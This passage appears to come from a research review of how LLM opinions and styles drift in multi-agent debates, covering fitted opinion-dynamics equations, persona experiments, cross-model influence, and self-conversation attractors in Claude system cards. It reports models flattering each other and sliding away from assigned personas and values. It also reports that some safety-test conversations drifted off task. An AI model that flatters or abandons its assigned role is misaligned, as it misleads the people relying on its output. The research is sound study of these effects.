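The descriptions of individual models also changed between versions. GPT-4.1 was first described as generally following moral rules but breaking them when the gain is large. The later poster gives it an "impartial utilitarian profile". The first abstract attributed the groups' shift to reduced sensitivity to norms or greater impartiality, while the published abstract offers these only as examples of "diverse profiles". The evidence for the higher ratings in personal dilemmas is much stronger than the evidence for any of these explanations.

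### How close the human parallel is

The comparison with people began with an earlier experiment by Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, in which groups of four or five people judged dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. According to Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), a blog post that reprints the study's highlights, the groups' joint judgments were more utilitarian than individual ones. But discussion did not change what the members thought individually, so they had agreed to a verdict that they "did not necessarily buy into personally".

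The models gave their ratings after the discussion, supposedly in private, so the equivalent human measure is the second private judgment. The models shifted on this measure but people showed no lasting shift, so the models resemble human groups less than the shared term "utilitarian boost" implies.

Answering in private also separates a model from the group less than it would a person. A person who leaves a group can stop thinking about its arguments, or feel free to admit having disagreed all along. Each copy of the model gave its private rating with the whole discussion still in its context, including its own earlier ratings. It could have repeated its group rating out of inertia like GPT-4.1's in the Reddit debates. Asking each copy again in a new conversation wouldn't help, because it would have no memory of the discussion. A better test would remove the copy's own messages from the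 transcript before asking for its private view.

In the human study, groups also felt less stressed than individuals after judging the dilemmas, and Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that sharing responsibility makes it easier to accept harming someone. They looked for a similar pattern in the models' writing. One automatic classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments as expressing disgust and 37% as neutral, compared with 19% and 51% of group arguments. But a model that has decided the harm is acceptable will naturally describe it with less disgust, so the higher rating may have caused the calmer language rather than the reverse.

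Extended reasoning doesn't seem to explain the human shift either. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about their reasons before choosing gave more weight to norms. Disagreement within the group may matter more. *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (2020) linked utilitarian judgments in human groups to minority influence and found no significant majority influence. A group of identical model copies rarely contains a real minority, so even if its final rating resembles a human group's, the copies may have reached that rating differently.

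All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not shift by the same amount or in the same direction. In Wang and Koch's experiment with moral dilemmas, GPT-5.4 became more confident in its first answer when two of three copies argued against it, which would make a self-reinforcing shift harder to start. But Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can still magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn a model's own preference. These effects didn't grow steadily with the number of agents. Group size also mattered for GPT-4.1, since a test with pairs alone would have missed its shift.

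## The model's own view pulls debaters away from the positions they were given

When identical copies of a model discussed whether a parent should choose between two children, their shared tendencies probably did more to raise the ratings than anything only one copy knew. Such tendencies are easier to detect if the experimenter assigns each debater's starting position. If a model keeps moving from its assigned position toward another, whatever its partner argues, the partner is probably not the main cause.

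Brockers and colleagues tested this by assigning opinions to two copies of a model, letting them talk for five rounds, and estimating how much of each change in opinion came from the partner. The 2026 revision of their paper covers six models. Four are small or older models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral retrained to undo its safety training. The others are GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off.

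### Giving a debater an opinion

The twelve topics ranged from settled science, such as whether the Earth is flat, to matters of taste, such as whether pizza is better than sushi. For each topic, the researchers ran 25 discussions for every combination of starting opinions from −2 to +2. To create a debater, they told a separate copy of the model that it was a person who held a given opinion and had it write that person's thoughts. They then put those thoughts in the debater's system prompt, with an instruction to always answer as that person.

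This didn't always work. Llama twice had to write the thoughts of someone who strongly disagrees that vaccinations are necessary. In one attempt, it complained about toxic ingredients and drug company profits, and the resulting debater rated the statement −1.98. In the other, it began by noting that it does not promote anti-vaccination views, and that debater rated the statement +1.99, almost as far from its assigned opinion as the scale allows. Brockers and colleagues measured each debater's opinion before the discussion began, so such failures did not count as drift.

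They also recorded each model's default stance, the position it takes when asked alone with no assigned opinion. The table shows some of these stances on the same scale.

| Statement | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is an important issue to address | +2.00 | +2.00 | +1.88 |
| The Earth is flat | −1.91 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| The global distribution of wealth is fair | −1.05 | −1.96 | −1.00 |
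| Abortions should be legal | +0.89 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Social media has a positive impact on society | +0.78 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Pizza is better than sushi | +0.03 | +0.38 | +0.97 |

A default stance depends partly on the wording of the question. Grok also gave −1 to the statement that social media does *not* have a positive impact, so it disagreed with both versions.

### An equation for one round

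Brockers and colleagues describe the change in a debater's opinion after each round as the sum of four pulls and some noise. For a debater with opinion *A* whose partner has opinion *B*, the pulls are:

- **Interaction:** *α × e^(−t/τ) × (B − A)*. The debater moves some fraction of the way toward its partner.
- **Topic bias:** *β × e^(−t/τ) × (b − A)*. The debater moves toward a fixed point *b*, the attractor, which depends on the model and the topic but not on the partner.
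- **Agreement bias:** *γ × e^(−t/τ) × (2 − A)*. The debater moves toward +2, "strongly agree", whatever the statement is.
- **Anchoring bias:** *δ × e^(−t/τ) × (S − A)*. Only the debater that speaks second feels this pull, toward the first speaker's starting opinion *S*.

The factor *e^(−t/τ)*, where *t* is the number of rounds already completed, makes each pull fade. It equals 1 in the first round and falls to about 0.37 after *τ* rounds. Each pull has its own *τ*, so one can fade while another persists.

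The negated statements separate topic bias from agreement bias, because negating a statement reverses the sign of the attractor, but agreement bias still pulls toward +2.

Suppose two debaters start at −2 and +1, with an interaction strength of 0.2, a topic pull of 0.4 toward +1.5, and no other pulls. In the first round, the debater at −2 moves 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 toward its partner and 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 toward +1.5, which takes it to 0. The debater at +1 moves 0.6 down toward its partner and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 up toward +1.5, which takes it to +0.6. The table compares this with the effect of each pull alone.

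| | First debater | Second debater | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | +1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Interaction alone | −1.4 | +0.4 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Topic bias alone | −0.6 | +1.2 | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| Both | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

In this example, interaction and topic bias each narrow the gap by the same amount, even though with topic bias alone neither debater responds to its partner. The two effects differ only in how they change the average position. Interaction leaves it at −0.5, because the debaters move equally far toward each other, so the whole shift to +0.3 comes from the model's own view.

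### How much each pull explained

In the actual discussions, opinions moved most in the first round or two and changed little afterward. The two debaters' opinions moved closer together with every model except Grok, whose debaters stayed about as far apart as they began.

Brockers and colleagues compared the pulls by fitting versions of the equation with only one pull each and checking how well each predicted the opinion changes. Topic bias alone was the best predictor in all six models, and interaction alone was second best in most. The attractors lay near the scientific consensus on the science topics and closer to neutral on matters of taste.

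Interaction played a relatively larger part in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two most capable models, where its estimated effect tended to exceed that of topic bias. Yet these models' opinions moved least overall, so the larger part played by interaction doesn't mean they were more open to persuasion. Brockers and colleagues point out that interaction looks large partly because the biases were so small. Grok's topic bias on climate change was so weak that the opinion it pulled debaters towards could have been almost anywhere on the scale. Grok's debaters mostly kept the opinions they had been given, which is good role-playing if the aim is to simulate people who disagree.

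The attractors correlated with the models' default stances, but the two did not always match. When asked alone, Llama mildly agreed that humans have free will (+0.86), yet its fitted attractor on that topic was −1.99. One reason may be that Llama also had a strong agreement bias. With this bias pulling toward +2 and the attractor pulling toward −2, a debater could settle near neutral, so the fitted attractor alone doesn't show where the debates ended. Qwen was biased toward disagreeing, while GPT-4o-mini and Grok had almost no bias either way.

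The anchoring result is harder to interpret. In five of the six models, the estimated anchoring bias was negative, so the second speaker tended to move away from the first speaker's opening position. In the first round, that position is also the partner's current opinion, so a negative anchoring bias cancels some of the interaction and makes the second speaker less responsive than the first. That seems to conflict with Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's finding that the agent who starts wins more often. But anchoring alone predicted almost none of the movement, so this result is weak evidence against an advantage for the first speaker.

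The pulls also faded at very different rates. Llama's topic pull fell to about a sixth of its initial strength after one round, while DolphinMixtral's lost only about a tenth. If both pulls in the worked example fell to a sixth after the first round, the debaters would then move only from 0 and +0.6 to 0.12 and 0.64, instead of to 0.72 and 0.84. Debaters can therefore settle well short of the attractor, and their final opinions can make the model's own view look milder than it is.

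When a model was uncertain and spread its probability over several ratings, its next change of opinion tended to vary more. The correlation was 0.95 for Qwen, but Llama's was only 0.38, which could easily be chance. Two debaters with a neutral average can therefore behave differently. GPT-4o-mini's neutral averages usually came from choosing the neutral option, while Llama's often came from spreading its probability over several options.

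### Changing the default by training

If topic bias comes from what a model learned in training, more training should change the opinion that debaters drift toward. Brockers and colleagues tested this with Mixtral and climate change. They collected about 30,000 Telegram messages about climate change, had GPT-4o-mini rate each one from −2 to +2, and picked the 725 closest to each whole number. They then trained five versions of Mixtral, one for each level of opinion, and had them debate.

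| Starting opinion | Attractor, original Mixtral | Attractor, retrained Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1.29 | −0.28 |
| −1 | +1.47 | +1.10 |
| 0 | +1.72 | +1.24 |
| +1 | +1.95 | +1.44 |
| +2 | +1.98 | +1.81 |

When the original Mixtral played strong climate sceptics, the debaters drifted toward +1.29, which is clear agreement that climate change matters. After the model was trained on sceptical messages, they drifted toward a point slightly below neutral. The debate procedure was the same in both cases, which is good evidence that the pull comes from the model rather than the debate setup.

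Training weakened the model's original view but did not replace it. The version trained on the most sceptical messages still had an attractor 1.7 points above the opinion it was supposed to hold, and the version trained on mildly sceptical messages had an attractor on the opposite side of neutral from its intended opinion. These results cover only one model and one topic, and Mixtral's view of climate change may be unusually hard to shift because its original training data probably included so much text that treats the issue as important.

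The retrained model also had a stronger interaction effect, 0.119 compared with 0.045. Brockers and colleagues suggest that its debaters' own attractors had moved toward their assigned opinions, so interaction accounted for more of the remaining movement.

### Why averaging cannot explain the movement

The simplest mathematical account of a debate leaves out the model's own view. The DeGroot model extends repeated averaging from two debaters to a group of any size. *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) explains that the group normally converges on a weighted average of its starting opinions.

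People often stop short of agreement, however. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), a survey of such models, describes the Friedkin–Johnsen model as DeGroot's with stubborn participants. Each one is also pulled back toward a fixed opinion, usually the one it started with:

*new A = λ × [(1 − w) × A + w × B] + (1 − λ) × A₀*

Here *A₀* is the starting opinion, *w* is the weight on the partner, and *λ* is openness to influence. If *λ* is 1, this is the DeGroot model. If *λ* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.25, debaters who start at −2 and +1 settle at −1 and 0. They move closer but never agree, because at those positions the pull of each debater's starting opinion balances the pull of its partner.

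Both models only take averages, so no participant can leave the range of the starting opinions. In the equation from Brockers and colleagues, participants can leave that range. If the pulls in the worked example never faded, both debaters would approach +1.5, beyond where either started.

Studies disagree about how well classical opinion models describe language models. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) put five identical agents with different starting stances into a discussion and found that their opinions largely followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model. DeepSeek V3 fitted it best and Mistral Large worst. But five different starting stances can cover much of the scale, and if the model's default stance lies among them, it can pull every agent toward itself without moving any outside the starting range. The rule that opinions stay within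 the starting range is tested more strongly when all participants start on the same side of the model's own view.

Pokharel and Dantu's medical discussions, in which Llama left the starting range, directly test this rule. Three copies of a model listed likely diseases for a set of symptoms and gave each disease a probability. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and that of one other copy, then revised its list. The researchers ran ten cases three times each for three models and looked at the probability given to the correct disease.

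| Model | Runs that left the starting range by more than 10 percentage points | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 22 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 8 points |

With a threshold of only 2 points, all three models broke the rule in about 75% of runs. But the test compares the highest of fifteen later probabilities with the highest of three initial ones, so small random changes will often produce a new maximum. Only Llama broke the rule by a large margin in most runs.

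To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu give each copy a hidden "anchor", an opinion that pulls on it throughout the discussion:

*new A = A + α × (neighbour − A) + β × (anchor − A)*

This equation is close to the one from Brockers and colleagues if theirs includes only interaction and topic bias, and its pulls never fade. If the anchor is the copy's starting opinion, this equation becomes a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The estimated pull was about equally strong in all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, but its direction differed. Llama's anchors typically lay 33 percentage points outside the starting range, compared with 10 for the other two models.

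Adding adjustable numbers to an equation nearly always improves its fit to the data used to set them, so Pokharel and Dantu fitted the equation to two runs of each case and predicted the third. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average change. Including the hidden anchor raised the score for Llama from about 0.05 to 0.44. It made almost no difference for Qwen, and it lowered the score for gpt-oss from 0.13 to −0.94, probably because the anchor was fitting noise in that case.

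The hidden anchor is therefore well supported for only one of the three models, Llama, and even there it may not be a belief the model held before the discussion. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchor from the changes they wanted to explain, and they did not run a control without peers. If Llama becomes more confident whenever it rereads its own diagnosis, that effect would also appear as an anchor in their equation.

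In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence that models have a default stance on political questions. They simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They then compared equations that predicted the agents' opinions with and without a pull toward a single opinion shared by all the agents. Adding that pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81 to 88% for Llama and 56 to 66% for Qwen. It also reduced the error for Gemma, except on climate change.

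The agents' own starting opinions hardly mattered, even though the prompts kept reminding them of those opinions. In the fitted equations, the starting opinion never had a weight above 0.04, while the shared opinion had a weight between 0.17 and 0.37. On Probine and colleagues' scale from −1 to +1, according to Llama's fitted equation for climate change, agents that all started at −1 would eventually reach about +0.57, and agents that all started at +1 would reach about +0.70.

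Some of this pull could come from the measuring method. Probine and colleagues scored each post by its similarity to one text in favour and one against. If a bland post scores +0.4 by that method, a group whose posts become bland will appear to have moved toward +0.4. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pull may combine several effects, including this one. But Brockers and colleagues found a similar pull when they asked agents for their ratings directly, so the measuring method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

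### Taking the discussion away

Removing the other participants and seeing whether the movement continues tests the pull of a model's own view more directly than an equation can. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, did this with much newer models. Ten copies of a model played characters with different opinions on subsidies for electric cars, such as a sceptical rural mechanic and an enthusiastic early buyer. For 20 rounds they wrote statements, read each other's, and answered a six-question survey, which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 to +1. In the control, the characters answered the same survey 20 times and could see their own earlier answers, but they wrote no statements and read nothing from the others.

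The next table shows the final spread of the ten opinions, measured by standard deviation. The spread started at 0.47 in every case. Some of the control figures are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Model | After discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
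| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

In five of the six models, the characters' opinions drew together without any discussion. Claude Opus 5's characters converged as much alone as in a group, so without the no-discussion control, talking would have seemed to help them find common ground. Claude Sonnet 5's characters stayed further apart when they talked than when they didn't. Only GPT-4.1's characters grew further apart on their own, and discussion clearly brought their opinions closer.

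The pattern changed when the characters had stronger convictions. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues created five firm supporters and five firm opponents of the subsidies, including the head of a taxpayers' union and a climate scientist who considered the subsidies a moral necessity. They tested five of the models.

| Model | Kept their side without discussion | Kept their side in discussion | Average movement without discussion | Average movement in discussion |
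|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 97% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Without discussion, no character changed sides in any model. With discussion, 40% of Claude Opus 5's characters no longer held their original side. Half of those had crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended at exactly neutral. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that discussion caused these changes. The control without discussion supports them, although it also removed the task of writing statements. Opus 5's characters still moved about half as far alone as they did in a group.

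A strong persona may suppress a model's own view until an opponent makes arguments the model already finds convincing. If so, more characters should switch toward the model's default stance than away from it, while ordinary mutual influence should affect both sides about equally. Counting the switches in each direction would help distinguish the two explanations.

These results also complicate the idea that more capable models stick to their assigned opinions, as Grok's debaters did. Claude Opus 5 is far more capable than GPT-4.1, yet its characters yielded most and GPT-4.1's yielded least. The tests covered only economic policy, with three to five repeats for each model, so the order could differ on moral questions.

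### Personas that do not express their assigned values

Most of the failures in Atif and colleagues' persona experiment happened before any drift. The researchers modelled each persona on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and work. Each persona had a position on two dimensions. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal freedom.

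Pairs of personas from different cultures held about 4,000 conversations on 15 topics, including remote work, the retirement age and limits on farmers' water use. Conversations lasted about ten turns, and a typical persona took part in six conversations. After each one, the model summarized the discussion and any change in the persona's views, and carried that summary into the next one. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each persona had expressed.

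| Model | Expressed assigned values at first | Drifted later | Balanced on both dimensions (19.8% assigned) | Traditional and survival-minded (10.3% assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 39.2% |

The last two columns show the final make-up of the population. Under Gemini and Gemma, personas with balanced values fell from 20% of the population to about 7%, while the traditional and survival-minded group nearly quadrupled, even though fewer than 7% of personas drifted in any model.

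Both results can be true because Atif and colleagues measured drift from the first two conversations, not from the assigned values. Suppose 20 of 100 personas are assigned balanced views, but 12 of them sound survival-minded from the first conversation onward. None of the 12 has drifted, but the population has lost more than half of its moderates. A researcher who reported only the drift rate would correctly describe this population as stable, but might wrongly assume that it still resembled the people in the survey.

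The low drift rate is also partly due to how they calculated it. They compared a persona's first two conversations with its complete history, which includes those two. For a persona with six conversations, the first two make up a third of the complete history, so a change has to be fairly large or early to show up.

A persona that fails in the first two conversations may still have adopted its values at the start. Those conversations contain about 20 turns, and Brockers and colleagues found that most movement happens in the first exchange or two. A persona could start with the right values, lose them early in the first conversation, and still count as one that never adopted them. Asking each persona about its values before its first conversation would distinguish these cases.

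The pull of a default stance does not explain the whole distortion. Atif and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models leaned toward Western, educated and liberal views, but many of these personas moved toward traditional and survival values instead. The topics may be partly responsible. Nearly all of them concern jobs, prices, pensions or the cost of education, so any sensible discussion of them will involve economic security, whatever the speaker's other values are. The judge could easily read that as a survival orientation.

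The judge was not very reliable. On 40 conversations, its chance-corrected agreement with two human annotators was 0.41 out of 1. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as rough estimates. Early failures outnumber later changes by enough that the difference would remain even if the judge made many errors, but the exact share of failures is uncertain.

Telling a persona to be persuasive also raised the odds that it would fail to express its assigned values, by a factor of about three for Gemini and Gemma and about five for GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings out a general style of argument learned in training, which competes with the persona. This is a plausible problem for any debate in which models are told to win.

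In a smaller test, the researchers removed details such as age, religion and occupation and gave the model only the assigned values. The share of personas that expressed those values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 39% for Gemma. This suggests that a detailed biography can distract a model from its assigned values. However, the 82 personas in this test were spread evenly over all combinations of values, so only about one in nine would have been balanced on both dimensions, compared with one in five in the main sample. Models had the most trouble with balanced personas, so having fewer of them could account for some of the improvement. Testing the same 82 personas with their biographies restored would show how much.

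## What happens in long debates between different models

When two copies of one model debate, both tend toward the same default stance. Two different models may have different defaults, and they also write differently. For example, one might praise its partner in every reply while the other repeatedly comments on how the discussion is going. Over a long debate, either model could adopt the other's opinions, writing style, or both.

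In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for both kinds of change in 20-turn debates. Their 20 topics included the death penalty, medical aid in dying and tuition-free college, along with lighter ones such as New Year's resolutions and Pokémon GO. In the system prompt, they told one model that it "intrinsically" believed the case for a proposal and the other that it believed the case against. They asked for thoughtful contributions to an online forum and did not mention winning or agreeing.

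Each debate paired a model with either a copy of itself, which Ko and Geiping call self-play, or a different model. The seven models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Nemotron 3 Nano, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5. Most are small, cheap models, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

### Measuring where a conversation goes

Ko and Geiping used a program called SBERT to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Answers about the death penalty would normally have very different numbers from answers about Pokémon GO, so the researchers subtracted the average for each topic. The remaining numbers describe how an answer differs from others on the same topic.

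They then compared the last answers of each debate with the models' last answers in self-play, where each model debates its own copy. Suppose that on one topic, models A and B end self-play 10 units apart. When they debate each other, A's last answer lies 2 units along the straight line from its self-play answer toward B's, and B's lies 5 units along the line toward A's. A's pull toward B is then 0.2, and B's pull toward A is 0.5. A's dominance over B is B's pull minus A's, or 0.3. The two models now end 3 units apart instead of 10, a contraction of 70%. Real answers also move off the line, so both models can be pulled toward each other and still finish far apart.

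### Whether each model has its own ending

In self-play, the models' answers started out similar and moved toward different regions of the map. This also happened when Ko and Geiping assigned no sides and called both models "discussants", so the opposing roles didn't cause it. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates, the answers ended up in regions similar to those in the first runs.

The regions are less distinct than the paper's main score suggests. The score is the average squared distance between one model's endings and its nearest rival's, divided by the spread of the first model's endings. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as separation, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score can never fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups always includes the spread of the first group. Two models with the same distribution of endings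 would score 2.

A more convincing test in the appendix measures how well the endings cluster by model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was only 0.07, but when the researchers shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, they almost never got one that high. So knowing which model wrote an answer helps predict where it will fall, although the regions overlap a lot. Ko and Geiping add that endings cluster more by model than by topic, but this comparison is biased against topic because they had already subtracted each topic's average.

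### Who moves toward whom

Contraction averaged 23.6% over the 17 listed pairs of models. The list includes the Grok–Qwen pair twice, and counting it once would leave 16 pairs and raise the average by less than a percentage point. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano contracted most, by 68.0%. Grok and Gemini ended slightly further apart than in self-play (−1.3%), and none of Grok's five pairings contracted by more than 12%.

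Some contraction would probably occur even if neither model affected the other's style. A debate about the death penalty might turn to wrongful convictions, and both models' last answers would then be about that. Two separate self-play debates could easily end on different subjects, such as deterrence and cost, which would put their last answers further apart.

The next table shows how far each model moved, on average. Both distances are fractions of the distance between the two self-play endings.

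| Model | Pull toward partner | Sideways movement | Number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Gemini | 0.540 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Grok | 0.517 | 0.89 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.77 | 6 |
| Qwen | 0.357 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.73 | 5 |

A pull above zero is weak evidence of influence, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose A's self-play answer, B's self-play answer and A's answer in their joint debate are all equally far apart. They then form an equilateral triangle, which gives A a pull of 0.5 and a sideways movement of 0.87. Grok's and Gemini's averages are very close to these values, so their answers in debates with other models were about as far from their own self-play answers as from their partners'. Their partners may have influenced them strongly, or these models may seldom reach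 the same answer twice.

Ko and Geiping compared the sideways movement with ordinary variation, using each model's self-play endings on other topics. The movement averaged 0.82 in the real debates and 0.75 in this comparison, so most of it probably had little to do with the partner. They give no such comparison for the pull, but they could make one by calculating how far a repeated self-play debate seems to move toward a partner that took no part in it.

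The result for Claude Haiku is more reliable because its pull was low, and chance variation raises a model's pull. Haiku also had positive dominance over all five of its partners, though its 0.04 over Qwen is indistinguishable from zero. Its dominance over the other four was between 0.26 and 0.54. Qwen dominated its other four partners by 0.21 to 0.40.

These rankings depend on the method of averaging. Ko and Geiping compared the models topic by topic, but when they averaged each model's endings over all the topics first, contraction rose to 44.0% and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 comparisons. They prefer the topic-by-topic figures because averaging first cancels out much of the sideways movement and makes the models look closer than they were. Their reasoning is sound, but so many reversals are a good reason not to rely on the smaller differences.

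Ko and Geiping describe GPT-4.1 nano as "especially malleable" in their abstract, but they base this on debates with only one partner, GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model. The appendix gives a confidence interval of 0.586 to 0.742 for nano's pull, which covers only the uncertainty within that pairing and doesn't show how nano would respond to Claude or Grok.

It is fairer to compare models that faced the same partner. GPT-4o mini's dominance was 0.36 over nano and 0.25 over both Nemotron and Gemini, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The evidence supports the narrower claim that nano moved further toward GPT-4o mini than GPT-4o mini moved toward nano. Among models with several partners, Nemotron had the strongest pull. The paper's conclusion gives GPT-4o mini as its example of a malleable model, though two of the seven models had a weaker pull.

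### Habits that spread

To interpret the movement on the map, Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every answer for traits such as flattery and agreement. In self-play, Claude Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, with 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen was next with 0.12.

Haiku's partners picked up the habit. Their scores averaged 0.15 higher when they debated Haiku than when they debated their own copies, and no other model raised its partners' scores by more than 0.04. In a debate about banning mobile phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini praised the question as "a critical metacognitive insight" and later began describing the pattern of the exchange itself.

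Flattery spread most from Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, which raised their partners' flattery scores by 0.08 to 0.12. When GPT-4o mini and Gemini debated school uniforms, they gradually stopped arguing and thanked each other for the enriching exchange in nearly every turn. Haiku's partners flattered slightly less than they did when debating copies of themselves.

This is better evidence of influence than the distances on the map, because it averages a specific habit over whole debates. Part of the effect may still be courtesy, since a model has to discuss the conversation to reply to a comment about it. A stronger test would be to replace Haiku with another partner halfway through and check whether the habit continues.

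The exchanges also became friendlier, whichever models were debating. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last three. Rebuttals and phrases expressing uncertainty both became less than half as common.

### Sounding alike and still disagreeing

Models can adopt a friendlier tone without moving closer in opinion. After every turn, Ko and Geiping asked each model to rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements favoured the proposal and some opposed it, which limits the effect of agreement bias.

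Gemini, Qwen and the GPT models generally moved toward neutral, whichever side they started on. In some debates, a GPT model that was supposed to oppose the proposal came to support it. Grok kept an extreme position throughout. These results don't fit a single rule, such as compromising or adopting the dominant model's view.

Grok held to strong support, but its default stance may partly explain this, since it also leaned toward support when it had no assigned side. Averages over all 20 topics can also mislead. Supporting the death penalty and supporting tuition-free college both count as "support", though few people would call them the same value. Opinions that shift in opposite directions on different topics could leave the average unchanged.

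Ko and Geiping note that Grok's answers could become similar on the map while the opinions behind them stayed different, because SBERT's numbers reflect the whole text, including its subject, vocabulary and tone, and the position it defends is only a small part of that. For example, two models might be discussing the man who skipped his sister's wedding for an exam. One writes, "You make a thoughtful point about family, but he was right to go." The other writes the same sentence with "wrong" in place of "right". The two answers would lie very close together on the map, even though the models disagree about whether the man made the right choice.

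Conversely, a blunt answer and an effusive one can support the same verdict. Contraction therefore can't be used to measure agreement, and Qian's debates showed that polite language can't either.

### Claude talking to itself

Researchers had noticed conversations between models drifting toward a characteristic ending before Ko and Geiping measured it. Anthropic described the best-known case in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report released with the model. Its researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other, giving them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

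In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then expressed effusive gratitude and used spiritual or poetic language, and by 30 turns most were writing about cosmic unity. Some exchanged only emoji or descriptions of silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave the model a specific task or role.

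One proposed explanation, which Ko and Geiping attribute to the writer Scott Alexander, is that small biases compound as each copy replies with slightly more enthusiasm than its partner. If every reply were 10% more enthusiastic than the one before, enthusiasm would grow about 17-fold over 30 replies. Something similar seemed to happen when two copies of a model raised their rating of a parent's choice one point at a time.

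The explanation fits another of Anthropic's observations. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they hadn't reached the spiritual stage. If the explanation is right, they stopped before the bias had grown large. But it doesn't account for why the bias led to spirituality rather than, for example, ever more elaborate jokes. A good test would be to measure how much the tone changes in a single reply and use that to predict where a long conversation ends.

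Conversations between copies of later Claude models end differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic had each of several models hold 200 conversations of 30 turns with itself. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, but never in those of Claude 4.5 or later models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji (66% and 57% of conversations). Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but in 55% of its conversations the copies ended up discussing, in circles, why they couldn't end the conversation.

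Claude Haiku 4.5 talked mainly about the conversation itself in half of its self-conversations. Ko and Geiping found the same habit in its debates on assigned topics, so the habit appears to come from the model rather than from either experiment's instructions. Anthropic is unsure whether such patterns amount to personalities in any meaningful sense or are only habits of style learned in training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has no section on self-conversations.

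### Drift away from the assistant

Developers train language models to write as a particular character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly models stay in that character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the numbers each model computes internally as it writes. They then subtracted the average for these roles from the average for the normal assistant to get a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how assistant-like the model currently is.

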